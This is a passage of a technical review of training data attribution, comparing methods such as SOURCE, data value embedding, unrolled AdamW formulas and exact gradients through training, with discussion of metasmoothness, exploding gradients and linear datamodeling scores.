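*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the assumptions of constant averages and independence allow the shared products to factor out in this way.

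In a direction of curvature h, r multiplies the average gradient by (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h. For η = 0.1 and K = 100, the table compares this factor with the plain inverse and with a damped inverse whose damping is λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1.

| Curvature h | SOURCE factor | Damped inverse, 1/(h + λ) | Plain inverse, 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 1,000 |

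A damped influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with one segment. This gives a meaning to the damping constant, which researchers otherwise have to tune by hand. A short run or a low learning rate calls for strong damping, because training doesn't move the parameters far in the flat directions.

Averaging over a segment loses the order of events within it. Treating the one-parameter run as a single segment gives a derivative of +0.073, which has the wrong sign. Splitting the run after its first step gives −0.031, and three one-step segments give the exact −0.0625. (These figures use the product of factors instead of the exponential.) With positive curvature, the exponential always lies between 0 and 1, so SOURCE also can't describe effects that oscillate or grow because the learning rate is too high for the curvature. The practical version uses EK-FAC, which has no negative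 curvature, so it also misses effects that grow because of negative curvature.

SOURCE estimates the average effect over random batch orders instead of the effect in one run, so it doesn't need a record of when training used each example. Bae and colleagues tested it against models retrained on half of the data, averaging the results over 5 to 100 seeds for each subset. The models had between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. With scores from one training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. With scores averaged over ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

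Two further experiments broke the assumptions of implicit differentiation. In one, the researchers corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and stopped training after three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on the fully trained models. In the other, the researchers trained a network on one set of images and then on another, and asked how the first set had affected the final model. SOURCE again performed well. It can handle the two stages by multiplying r₁ by S₂, whereas an influence function cannot separate them. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same curvature approximation, or about three times as much if the program first averages the parameters within each of three segments.

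### Data value embedding builds curvature from gradients

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep every step but replace each Hessian with a sum of products of gradients:

Hₜ ≈ Σ g_z g_zᵀ, summed over the examples z in the minibatch

Here g_z is the gradient of example z at step t. Let Pₜ be the product of the factors for all the steps after t. The data value embedding of an example used at step t is e_z = ηₜPₜg_z, which is the predicted change in the final parameters if that step had left the example out. Multiplying Pₜ by the factor for step t gives

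Pₜ₋₁ = Pₜ(I − ηₜHₜ) ≈ Pₜ − Σ e_z g_zᵀ

The program can therefore start with P = I at the last step and work backwards, using only the gradients it saved during training. The predicted effect on any measurement of leaving out an example is then the inner product of the example's embedding and the measurement's gradient. The same matrix P works for all measurements, whereas an ordinary backward pass must compute a separate vector λ for each one.

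The recursion also shows how training examples interact. For example, an early text on quantum computing has less effect if later examples have similar gradients, because the model would have learned much the same from them.

Replacing the Hessian with gradient products works best when the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The curvature of the loss with respect to the score that determines this probability is 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0099, but the squared gradient is 0.01² = 0.0001. If the label were the other answer, the squared gradient would be 0.9801. If each label occurs as often as the model predicts, the average squared gradient equals the curvature. If the model has memorized its training data and is always right, the gradient products underestimate the curvature by a factor of 99 in this example. Like the Gauss–Newton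 Hessian, they also leave out the curvature of the network's output.

P has one row and one column per parameter, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and treat each layer separately. On a language model with 410 million parameters, their method processed 668 examples per second after training, compared with 42 for an efficient implementation of influence functions. Most of the speedup comes from reusing gradients, so a researcher has to plan for this before training or repeat the training run.

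In a small digit classifier trained with SGD, the predictions had a high rank correlation with the effects of removing examples from the last epoch or from all epochs. In the 410-million-parameter model, examples from a brief period at the start of training had a large effect on the final result. The effect was much smaller for a long period afterwards, then rose gradually towards the end. Choosing training data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 improved the model almost as much as doing so throughout. This is evidence against keeping only the last steps, which would miss the early period.

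### Three classes of error

Wang and colleagues use the SGD formula even for models trained with Adam. Deng and colleagues, whose AdamW formula corrects this mismatch, divided the total error of such methods into three classes:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training run, for example in its optimizer, batches or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm errors come from approximations, such as using a derivative to predict a full removal.
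- System errors come from rounding and variation between GPU runs.

A training log records the batches and learning rates, so the main configuration error is using the wrong optimizer. Correcting it triples both the size of the matrix that the backward pass carries and the compute for each step.

The table extends the earlier comparison of the two formulas. It gives Spearman correlations between each formula's estimates and the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step, for models trained with AdamW at the highest and lowest learning rates in the main comparison.

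| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
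| Same | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The AdamW formula isn't better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula scored 0.707 and the AdamW formula scored 0.047.

Accuracy also falls as the number of later steps grows. Doubling the GPT-2 training set from 512 to 1,024 passages of 256 tokens each increased the run from 48 steps to 96. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the correlation for the AdamW formula fell from 0.672 to 0.327, but at 10⁻⁵ it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. For both digit classifiers, the formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch came near the end of training.

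Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's prediction error without retraining. The estimate sums terms that grow with the learning rate and with the square of the predicted change in the parameters. In the digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help researchers identify unreliable scores.

### Whether the low scores count against exact gradients

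The low correlation of 0.205 after a run of only 78 steps may not show how well derivative-based methods can work in general, because both formulas replace the exact Hessian with the gradient products from data value embedding. For every model except the fully connected network, they also cover only a random selection of the parameters, called a mask. Deng and colleagues averaged the scores over ten masks for each of the two language models.

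They attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order prediction. However, they measure this error as the difference between the actual and predicted changes in the parameters, which also includes any error from the approximate Hessian. Varying the learning rate doesn't separate these two sources of error, because both grow with the rate. At a very low rate, every factor I − ηH is close to I, so an inaccurate Hessian has little effect, and the first-order prediction is also accurate.

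The masks probably account for some of the low scores. With SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where curvature hardly matters, the SGD formula scored 0.969 for the fully connected network, which had no mask, but only 0.616 for the convolutional network, which had one.

The low correlations are therefore evidence against these approximations, but they don't show how well an exact gradient would have done on the same runs. That would require computing the exact gradient for some of those runs. Deng and colleagues leave an analysis of Ilyas and Engstrom's method to future work. Deng and colleagues' scores also aren't comparable with an LDS, because leaving one example out of one step has a much smaller effect than removing 1% of the data.

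### How far ahead to look when choosing data

Deng and colleagues used the AdamW formula to choose training data during a run. At each step, the program draws a batch of candidates, estimates how training on each one now would change the validation loss K steps later, and trains on the best. With K = 0, it estimates only the immediate effect. The opposite extreme is to score all the data over a completed run and then retrain on the best examples.

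A larger K accounts for more of how later training changes an example's effect, but errors in the estimate also build up over more steps. In the fully connected network, the best of four values of K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. This fits the earlier finding that predictions stay accurate for longer at low learning rates.

In all four settings, choosing data during training with a small K worked at least as well as scoring the whole run. For example, after fine-tuning on half of the candidates, Llama 3.2-1B had a perplexity on test questions (lower is better) of 1.886 with K = 2, 1.957 with AdamW scores from a whole run, and 2.152 with TracIn scores from a whole run.

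Accumulated error is a plausible explanation, but so is a change in the training path. Scores from a completed run describe the path the model took with all the data, and retraining on a selected half takes a different path. A program that chooses data during training always scores candidates at the current parameters. The researchers also chose K by validation performance, an advantage the whole-run method didn't have. The result therefore supports short horizons for approximate scores, but it doesn't show that effects over the whole run are unimportant.

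### Exact gradients over segments of training

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, shorten the calculation without simplifying the curvature. They want to find example weights that make a model perform well on a small, carefully chosen target dataset. Their method divides a training run into segments, usually ten or twenty, and repeats four steps:

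1. Give each training example a weight.
2. Train for one segment with these weights.
3. Compute the exact gradient of the target loss at the end of the segment with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights and continue training from the end of the segment.

After the last segment, training restarts from the original parameters with the latest weights. A full pass through the data therefore improves the weights ten or twenty times, while differentiating through the whole run would improve them only once.

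In the simplest version, every example has its own adjustable weight. The other version learns a function that assigns the weights, so it can also handle new examples. A separate, fixed model turns each example into a list of 4,608 numbers, x, and the weight is

w = log(1 + exp(a · x + b))

This expression is always positive. The chain rule multiplies each example's exact gradient entry by the derivative of its weight with respect to a and b, then sums the results over all examples. The method adjusts only 4,609 numbers, however large the dataset.

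Driss and colleagues trained reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The smallest had 0.5 billion parameters. The main dataset contained 155,577 comparisons between pairs of answers, collected from users of Arena, a website for comparing language models. With ten segments and batches of 128 comparisons, each segment has about 120 steps.

For a target set on science, mathematics and coding, the learned weights reduced the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. In a separate experiment against methods that score the examples and keep only the best, weighting reached 0.578 and TRAK, the best of the others, reached 0.619. This result doesn't isolate the benefit of exact gradients, because weighting can make small adjustments and revises them over many passes, while the other methods decide only once whether to keep or drop each example. Weighting also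 takes more compute. On a set of 30,000 comparisons, it needed at least four passes to outperform the methods that use less.

The other experiments tested different uses of the weights:

- **Bad data.** Adding 10,000 comparisons from suspected bots could harm the model. Weighting restored its performance in almost all cases, and the bots' weights fell during the process.
- **Synthetic labels.** Without weighting, adding 110,000 comparisons labelled by a language model to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human data alone. With weighting, the mixture did best.
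- **Other objectives.** When the target was to rank language models correctly, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.541 to 0.625. Training directly on a smooth version of the ranking objective gave only 0.325.
- **Larger models.** Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A function learned on 50,000 comparisons still helped when the researchers applied it to a set about three times as large.

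Weighting can also overfit the target set. When the target consisted of 3,000 expert comparisons, the first few updates improved the test loss on the full dataset, but later ones made it worse.

### What a segment leaves out

Both SOURCE and the method of Driss and colleagues use segments. SOURCE approximates the effects within each segment and carries them through to the end of training, whereas Driss and colleagues calculate the effects within a segment exactly but stop at its end. Their gradient therefore includes an example's benefit to the model at that point, even if later training erases it, and misses benefits that appear only in a later segment.

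In the one-parameter run, adding the gradients from three one-step segments gives +0.125 for the first example, the same as TracIn. A two-step segment followed by a one-step segment gives 0.125 − 0.125 = 0. Only a single segment covering the whole run gives the exact −0.0625. In a 120-step segment, the gradient accounts for the effect of an example in the first step on all 119 later steps, but it includes no later steps for an example in the last step.

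On 30,000 comparisons, Driss and colleagues found that using 234 one-step segments gave significantly worse results than differentiating through the whole pass. This shows that a single step is too short, but not how much ten segments lose. Deng and colleagues got their best results by looking only 2 to 25 steps ahead, but their approximate Hessian adds error at every step. An exact gradient doesn't have that error, which may be why longer segments helped Driss and colleagues.

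## When an exact gradient says little about real changes

An exact gradient can mislead because the program may have calculated the wrong derivative, or because the derivative may be right but hold only for changes too small to matter. Lowering an example's weight by 0.001 and repeating the training run tests the calculation. Only a change of realistic size, such as deleting the example entirely, tests whether the derivative is useful.

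In the one-parameter run, the derivative is correct but has the wrong sign for deleting the first example: it predicts a change of +0.0625, and the true change is −0.0156. If z is the reduction in the weight, the earlier polynomial for θ₃ gives a true change of

0.0625z · (1 − z − z²/4)

The derivative gives the part before the bracket, and the bracket is the fraction of the predicted change that actually happens. This fraction is 90% at z = 0.1. The true change stops growing at z = 0.43, returns to zero at z = 0.83 and is negative after that. More precise arithmetic would not predict this reversal, because the slope at z = 0 doesn't determine where the curve turns.

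The error in the first-order prediction depends on how fast the gradient of f changes. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between any two weight vectors, the error is at most ½β‖w − **1**‖², which is βk/2 when k examples are deleted. In the one-parameter run, β is 0.219 for weights between 0 and 1, so the error for the deletion is at most 0.109. The actual error is 0.078, which is larger than the predicted change.

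### How a long product explodes

The derivative can become enormous over a long training run. The backward pass multiplies λ, the gradient with respect to the optimizer state, by one Jacobian per training step, so if each step enlarges λ by even a small percentage, the growth compounds.

Lee and colleagues measured that λ grew by 0.4–0.5% per step in their 86-million-parameter language model. Over 1,000 steps, this growth multiplies λ by about 50 to 150. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, it would multiply λ by between 10⁵³ and 10⁶⁶, but the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰. Interpreted literally, this score means that removing one block of 512 tokens would change the test loss by that amount, although a language model's loss is normally below 10.

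A huge derivative can still be correct. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate this with the curve

0.1 · sin(ωx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

A larger ω makes the sine wave oscillate faster without making it taller. At ω = 1,000, the wave's slope reaches 32, so the first-order prediction of the change from moving x by 1 can be 32. But the wave can never change the curve by more than 0.2.

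The curve also has a broad trend, (x/10)², which the local slope doesn't show. Averaging the curve over random shifts in x smooths out the wave and leaves the trend. When the wave is fast, Metz and colleagues get a more reliable estimate of this average's slope from the curve's values at shifted points than from its exact derivatives, which vary too much from point to point. But for a training run, each value requires training another model, and the number of runs grows with the number of inputs, so the approach is impractical for 50,000 example weights.

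When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite and generally did not help them improve the training set-up. Infinite values can come from overflow or from the square root in Adam's update, which has infinite slope at zero. Even a finite gradient can be useless if the model's output oscillates rapidly as the training set-up changes.

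Limiting the size of λ removes the infinities but doesn't make the predictions accurate. Lee and colleagues repeated the same training run and clipped λ during the backward pass, which made every score finite. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, and neither was significantly different from zero. They tested only 12 removed subsets, so they could have missed a modest correlation. When clipping shrinks λ at one step, it also reduces the contributions of all earlier steps, so the result is no longer the exact gradient.

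### Where the growth comes from

A step of plain SGD multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so the displacement grows wherever h is negative or greater than 2/η.

Scieur and colleagues also give this threshold as the usual limit on the learning rate η for gradient descent. Neural network training tends to approach this limit. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. They called this the edge of stability.

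At the threshold, the factor is −1, so a displacement changes sign at every step without shrinking. Near the threshold, small differences in curvature have large effects. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If the curvature stayed at 19 for 100 steps, only 0.003% of a displacement would remain, while at 21 the displacement would grow about 14,000-fold. In a real run, the curvature moves up and down, which keeps training from diverging, but a small increase can be enough to make derivatives grow.

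This explanation for why standard routines give poor gradients is plausible but not established. Engstrom and colleagues leave the connection to future work. The threshold of 2/η is for full-batch gradient descent, while most of the runs in question use minibatches, momentum or Adam.

### What two studies measured

Metz and colleagues measured how the gradient grows in a simulated robot controlled by a small neural network. Each simulation step passes a state to the next, as a training step does, so the gradient contains the same kind of product. They compared a randomly initialized controller with a copy that had its parameters multiplied by 0.01. For the original controller, many eigenvalues of the step Jacobians (the factors by which a step stretches particular directions) had magnitudes above 1, and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. For the scaled-down copy, many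 eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient hardly grew. Whether a gradient explodes therefore depends on the parameter values at which it is computed as well as on the number of steps.

They found a similar contrast when they differentiated through the training of small digit classifiers with respect to the parameters of a learned optimizer, a neural network that computes the updates. The variance of the gradient grew modestly with the number of training steps at some values of these parameters and exponentially at others. They chose their example from ten candidates to show the instability clearly, and many other directions gave a smooth loss. Gradients can therefore explode in long runs, but they don't always.

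Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how training stretches or shrinks small differences in a network's starting parameters. They trained a network with 4,810 parameters on images of handwritten digits for 25 epochs and computed the full Jacobian of the final parameters with respect to the starting ones. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small differences along a set of perpendicular directions.

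| Stretching factor | Number of directions | Effect of training on a small difference |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1, in some cases by orders of magnitude | About 500 | Enlarges it |
| Very close to 1 | About 3,000 | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Below 1 | About 750 | Shrinks it |

They then changed the starting parameters by various distances and retrained. Along a typical direction with a factor near 1, the linear prediction was almost perfect even at a distance of 1,000, the largest they tried. Along the direction with the largest factor, the prediction broke down between 0.1 and 1. Beyond a distance of 1, most of the change was in directions where the linear prediction gave no change.

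These derivatives are with respect to starting parameters, not example weights, but the later training steps stretch or shrink an example's effect in the same way. Belrose and Scherlis also found that training hardly moves the parameters along the 3,000 unaffected directions, and that moving the trained parameters along them hardly changes the network's predictions on ordinary test images. A training example therefore probably affects those predictions mostly through the other directions, including some where the linear prediction fails early.

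### Measuring metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues use metasmoothness to measure whether a training routine will give useful gradients. The idea is to estimate a slope twice, at nearby settings, and see how much it changes. Let v be a direction in the space of settings and h a small step size. The estimated slope at w is

D(w) = (f(w + hv) − f(w)) / h

and the metasmoothness of f in that direction is

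S = |D(w + hv) − D(w)| / h

Despite the name, a smaller S means a smoother function. Computing S takes three training runs, at w, w + hv and w + 2hv. The computation doesn't use the gradient through training, so a numerical error in the backward pass can't affect S.

In the one-parameter run, lowering the first weight in steps of 0.1 gives slopes of 0.056 and 0.043, so S is 0.13. It is hard to say whether such a value is good or bad. S also depends on the measurement, which someone designing the training routine may not know yet.

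The empirical version avoids both difficulties by comparing the trained parameters from the three runs. Let θⱼ, θⱼ′ and θⱼ″ be the values of parameter j in the three runs, and let dⱼ = |θⱼ″ − θⱼ| be the distance between the first and last. Then

Ŝ = Σⱼ dⱼ · sign(θⱼ′ − θⱼ) · sign(θⱼ″ − θⱼ′) / Σⱼ dⱼ

A parameter that moves in the same direction both times counts as +1, and one that turns back counts as −1. The score is the average of these values, weighted by distance, so it lies between −1 and 1. Here a higher value means a smoother routine. For example:

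| Parameter | First run | Second run | Third run | Distance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| b | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +1 |

The score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, because the distances add up to 1.

The score can depend heavily on the step size. In the one-parameter run, steps of 0.1 in the first weight give the highest possible score, +1. With steps of 0.5, θ first rises and then falls, so the score is −1. A high score from small steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the gradient will predict the effect of a deletion. The weighting also ignores any parameter that moves away and returns exactly to its first value, because its distance is zero. The test covers only one starting point and one direction, but Engstrom and colleagues still found it useful.

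### Making an image classifier smoother

Their main study used a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. The settings they varied were the pixel values of 1,000 training images, about 3 million numbers, rather than example weights. They drew one random direction, trained three models for each version of the training routine, and compared the empirical scores. The standard versions were not metasmooth, but several changes helped:

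- **Wider layers.** Giving each layer more units consistently raised the score.
- **Earlier batch normalization.** Placing it before the activation function instead of after was one of the two most important changes.
- **Smaller outputs.** The other was to scale down the output of the last layer, about tenfold in a later experiment.
- **Average pooling.** Pooling combines neighbouring values into one. Max pooling keeps only the largest, so its slope jumps whenever a different value becomes the largest. An average has no such jumps.

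Engstrom and colleagues found these changes by trying a fixed list of options, not by deriving them from theory. The batch size also affected the score.

Across the versions tested, there was no clear trade-off between smoothness and accuracy. The most accurate routines were not always smooth, but the smoothest ones came close to the best accuracy. In a later experiment, a smoothed classifier reached 92.4% accuracy on the test images, compared with 92.8% for the corresponding standard one.

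To test whether the score predicts useful gradients, Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly changed the training pixels in the direction that should raise the validation loss. This worked much better for routines with high scores. Plots of the loss against changes to the training data were also much less jagged for those routines. These results are good evidence that the score helps when someone makes many small updates and recomputes the gradient each time, but weaker evidence about deletion, where one gradient has to predict the result of a single large change.

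Ilyas and Engstrom made similar changes before they used example weights. They multiplied the output of their ResNet-9's last layer by 0.04, widened its layers, and replaced max pooling with log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth approximation of the maximum. More recent methods also depend on smooth training. Chen and colleagues assume it in their 2026 work on many predictions, and Gunn's stability assumption limits all the higher derivatives as well.

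### Smoothing Adam

For language models, the most important change is the constant inside the square root of Adam's update. Without it, the slope of the root has no upper limit. A constant of 10⁻⁶ limits the slope to 500, and a constant of 10⁻⁸ limits it to 5,000. Ilyas and Engstrom used these two values for Gemma-2B and GPT-2.

The constant also changes how the model learns. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, parameters whose typical gradients are far below 0.001 take much smaller steps than Adam would normally give them. A very large constant can stop some parameters from learning, and Engstrom and colleagues found that it also makes training less smooth. Training was also less smooth when the learning rate was far above or below the best value, so they used the metasmoothness score to choose the constant and the learning rate together. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that predictions with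 the AdamW formula stayed accurate for longer at low learning rates.

It isn't always possible to find a training setting that lets a model learn and also gives stable gradients. Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model solved 189 of 200 arithmetic problems after conventional training, but none with a constant of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻². Limiting the size of the ordinary training gradients, or switching to the Muon optimizer, preserved its ability to do arithmetic, but no setting they tried both taught the model arithmetic and gave stable scores over the whole run.

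### Starting from a briefly trained model

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler remedy, which is to train the model for a few hundred steps, treat the result as the starting point, and differentiate only through the later steps. In their experience, this is enough to make training smooth.

A physics example in Metz and colleagues suggests why an exact gradient can sometimes be useful. They use an optimization procedure to pack disks of two sizes into a box, then differentiate the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. When the disks start in random positions, a slight change can lead to a completely different packing, so the derivatives vary widely. The same packing results despite a slight change if the disks start near a stable one, and earlier researchers had used the derivative successfully in that case. Early training may likewise determine which of many possible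 solutions a network approaches, so that later changes in the data have more predictable effects.

The gradient then omits the data's effect during the skipped steps. In a run of 2,000 steps, skipping 300 leaves out 15% of the training. If training uses an example both before and after the new starting point, the gradient counts only the later uses, and "deleting" the example means removing it only from those. This could matter a good deal, because Wang and colleagues found that data from a short period at the start of training had a large effect on the final language model. The remedy has no added drawback for someone who wants to know how fine-tuning data changed an existing model, because fine-tuning starts from a trained model anyway.

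The gradient can become unreliable over enough steps, even when they start from a trained model. Lee and colleagues computed gradients over stretches of training that began from partly trained versions of their 86-million-parameter model, with 256 text blocks per step. The LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. A few hundred further steps made the predictions useless, even though the model had already trained for far longer than Ilyas and Engstrom suggest.

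### Whose behaviour does a smoothed run describe?

All these remedies change the model being studied. Suppose someone asks why a deployed model gave a strange answer, but its exact gradient is useless because its developers trained it with max pooling or Adam's usual constants. A researcher could train a smoother version and compute a good gradient for it, but that gradient would explain the new model's behaviour rather than the deployed model's.

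Metz and colleagues make a similar point about replacing a chaotic system with a better-behaved one. If the goal is a good language model, developers can choose an architecture that is easier to differentiate through. But the goal of a physics simulation is to model the real system, and a less chaotic substitute can give biased answers. Investigating an existing model is like the physics case, because the goal is to understand that particular model.

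Lee and colleagues' results support the objection for individual examples. When they changed only the constant inside Adam's square root, the old and new rankings of the same text blocks had a correlation of 0.02, about as low as between two seeds. The smoothed run is therefore about as poor a guide to individual examples as a second run of the original routine would be. Only the broad patterns across kinds of text carried over.

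Engstrom and colleagues used a smoothed training routine to design changes to training data, and those changes also had much of their intended effect under a standard routine. This answers the objection when only the overall direction of an effect matters, as in choosing or altering a large body of training data. It doesn't show that the gradient entries of a smoothed model predict how a particular deletion would change the standard model. Testing that would require computing the entries with the smoothed routine and then retraining the standard model without various sets of examples.

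Ilyas and Engstrom argue that if a training routine is not smooth, the problem is the routine, not the gradient, because no method that adds up a fixed score for each example can predict the routine's behaviour well. This is true when the output jumps about by more than the effect in question. But an output can fluctuate under small changes and still follow a predictable trend over larger ones, as the sine curve shows. Scores fitted to many retrained models could then recover the trend, even though the exact gradient cannot.

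The objection is much weaker if developers use a smooth routine to train the model they intend to deploy, because the gradient then describes that model. The ResNet-9 results suggest that this lowers accuracy only slightly for a small image classifier. Lee and colleagues tried and failed to find such a routine for a language model trained from scratch, so whether one exists remains an open question.

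## Tests of the exact gradient: removing data and choosing data

The direct way to test the gradient is to remove training data, retrain, and compare the model's output with the output predicted from the gradient. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom did this for three models, each with a training routine they had chosen to be smooth.

One run trained a ResNet-9 from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 12 epochs, or 600 steps, and the measurements were its losses on 50 test images. The second run fine-tuned GPT-2 for four epochs on 4,608 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each, and the measurements were losses on held-out passages. The third trained low-rank adapters for the pretrained Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instructions paired with suitable responses. Its measurements were losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

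### Predictions after random removals

With a random 1% of the images removed, the exact gradient had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. On Gemma-2B the exact gradient scored 0.97, while the other two methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than random guessing. Scores for GPT-2 were also close to 1 when little data was removed.

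Because the LDS ignores scale, Ilyas and Engstrom also picked a random test example in each setting and plotted the predicted losses against the true ones. For small removals, the exact-gradient predictions nearly matched the true losses without any rescaling. So the method can predict how much a loss will change, as well as which removals will change it most.

Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients in 2026 to assess MAGE and SPELL. These gradients provide a larger test, with 500 measurements in each of two settings. The table covers both studies.

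| Model | Measurements | Data removed | LDS of exact gradient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 600 steps | 50 | 1% | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Gemma-2B, adapters only | 32 | 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 2,000 steps | 500 | 1% | 0.909 | Chen and colleagues |
| Same | 500 | 5% | 0.778 | Chen and colleagues |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on TinyStories | 500 | 1% | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
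| Same | 500 | 5% | 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |

Chen and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 figures over ten seeds, with a standard error of only 0.004 at 1%, so the good result doesn't depend on a lucky run. It is still lower than the earlier study's 0.96. The later classifier was trained for more than three times as many steps, used average pooling instead of log-sum-exp pooling, and was tested on ten times as many images. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment separates their effects.

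### Why accuracy falls as more data goes

Ilyas and Engstrom found that the score fell as they removed more data, and was clearly lower with 20% removed than with 1%. They attribute this to the curvature of f, which a straight line approximates less well as the weights move further from **1**.

A rough calculation shows how fast the decline should be. Suppose a researcher removes k random examples. Their effects have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the total effect typically grows as √k. The first-order forecast leaves out interactions between pairs of removed examples. There are about k²/2 pairs, and if the interactions also have mixed signs, their total grows as k. The error relative to the effect therefore grows as √k, so removing 5% of the examples instead of 1% should multiply it by √5, or about 2.2.

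The CIFAR-10 scores of Chen and colleagues roughly fit this. If the errors are uncorrelated with the predicted effects, a correlation of ρ means the typical error is √(1/ρ² − 1) times the typical predicted effect. This ratio is 0.46 for a score of 0.909 and 0.81 for a score of 0.778, a 1.8-fold increase. The estimate treats an average of rank correlations as an ordinary correlation, so the match is only tentative evidence that interactions account for much of the decline in scores.

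Ilyas and Engstrom describe their method as optimal, in some sense, among linear predictors. This is fair for small removals, but for large ones the best linear predictor differs from the tangent at **1**. A line fitted to models trained without 20% of the data could be more accurate for removals of that size, but fitting it would require training many such models.

### Full training and fine-tuning

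The score on TinyStories didn't fall between 1% and 5%, probably because the fine-tuning was very gentle. It used each passage only twice, and its peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, 120 times lower than the rate Chen and colleagues used to pretrain the same model.

When the steps are this small, f is close to a straight line. Take plain SGD with a tiny learning rate η. The parameters hardly move, so each example's gradient stays almost the same as at the start, θ₀. If the run uses every example once, the final parameters are approximately

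θ₀ − η Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ₀)

This is linear in the weights, and over such a short distance the measurement is nearly linear in the parameters too. AdamW divides by a running average that also depends on the weights, so the argument is only approximate for the actual run. By contrast, a ResNet-9 trained from scratch starts with random parameters and reaches about 90% accuracy. Each image's gradient changes greatly during training, and removing some images changes how the others' gradients develop.

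A score of 0.995 therefore confirms that the calculation is right but is weak evidence about harder cases. A much cruder method might have done well on the same run. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a formula with a simplified Hessian scored 0.969 at a very low learning rate.

Fine-tuning isn't always this easy to predict. The 2025 tests used a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT-2, 160 times the TinyStories rate, and the exact gradient still did well. TRAK and EK-FAC failed on Gemma-2B, which also suggests that the predictions there were not trivial.

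Fine-tuning also avoids the unstable early phase of training. The good results for language models in the table all come from fine-tuning a trained model, so they don't contradict Lee and colleagues' failure to get useful gradients through a whole training run. The only model in the table trained from scratch is a small image classifier. Chen and colleagues caution that their two settings differ in data, optimizer and architecture, so we can't attribute the difference between 0.778 and 0.996 to fine-tuning alone.

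### Is the comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC fair?

According to Ilyas and Engstrom, earlier attribution methods predict average behaviour over seeds, but their own test keeps the seed fixed. Some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 could therefore arise because the test measures something the older methods were not designed to predict.

The possible handicap is large. Each example's effect in one run can be treated as its average effect over seeds plus a part specific to that run. If the effects in two runs have a correlation of c, the average effects have a correlation of √c with the effects in any single run. For random removals, √c is roughly the highest LDS that a perfect predictor of the average could reach. At c = 0.05, which is within the range Lee and colleagues found for blocks of text, that limit is 0.22, so a score of 0.25 would be as good as anyone could expect from such a predictor.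 The correlation for CIFAR-10 images may be quite different, so this example only illustrates how much the choice of question can matter.

The seed doesn't explain all of the error. The forecasts of TRAK and EK-FAC were also wrong in scale by orders of magnitude, whereas in the example with c = 0.05, average effects would be only about a fifth of the size of single-run effects. EK-FAC also takes its derivatives at the trained model's parameters, so it has some information about the particular run. Its approximations probably cause part of the gap, which would fit the earlier analysis by Bae and colleagues.

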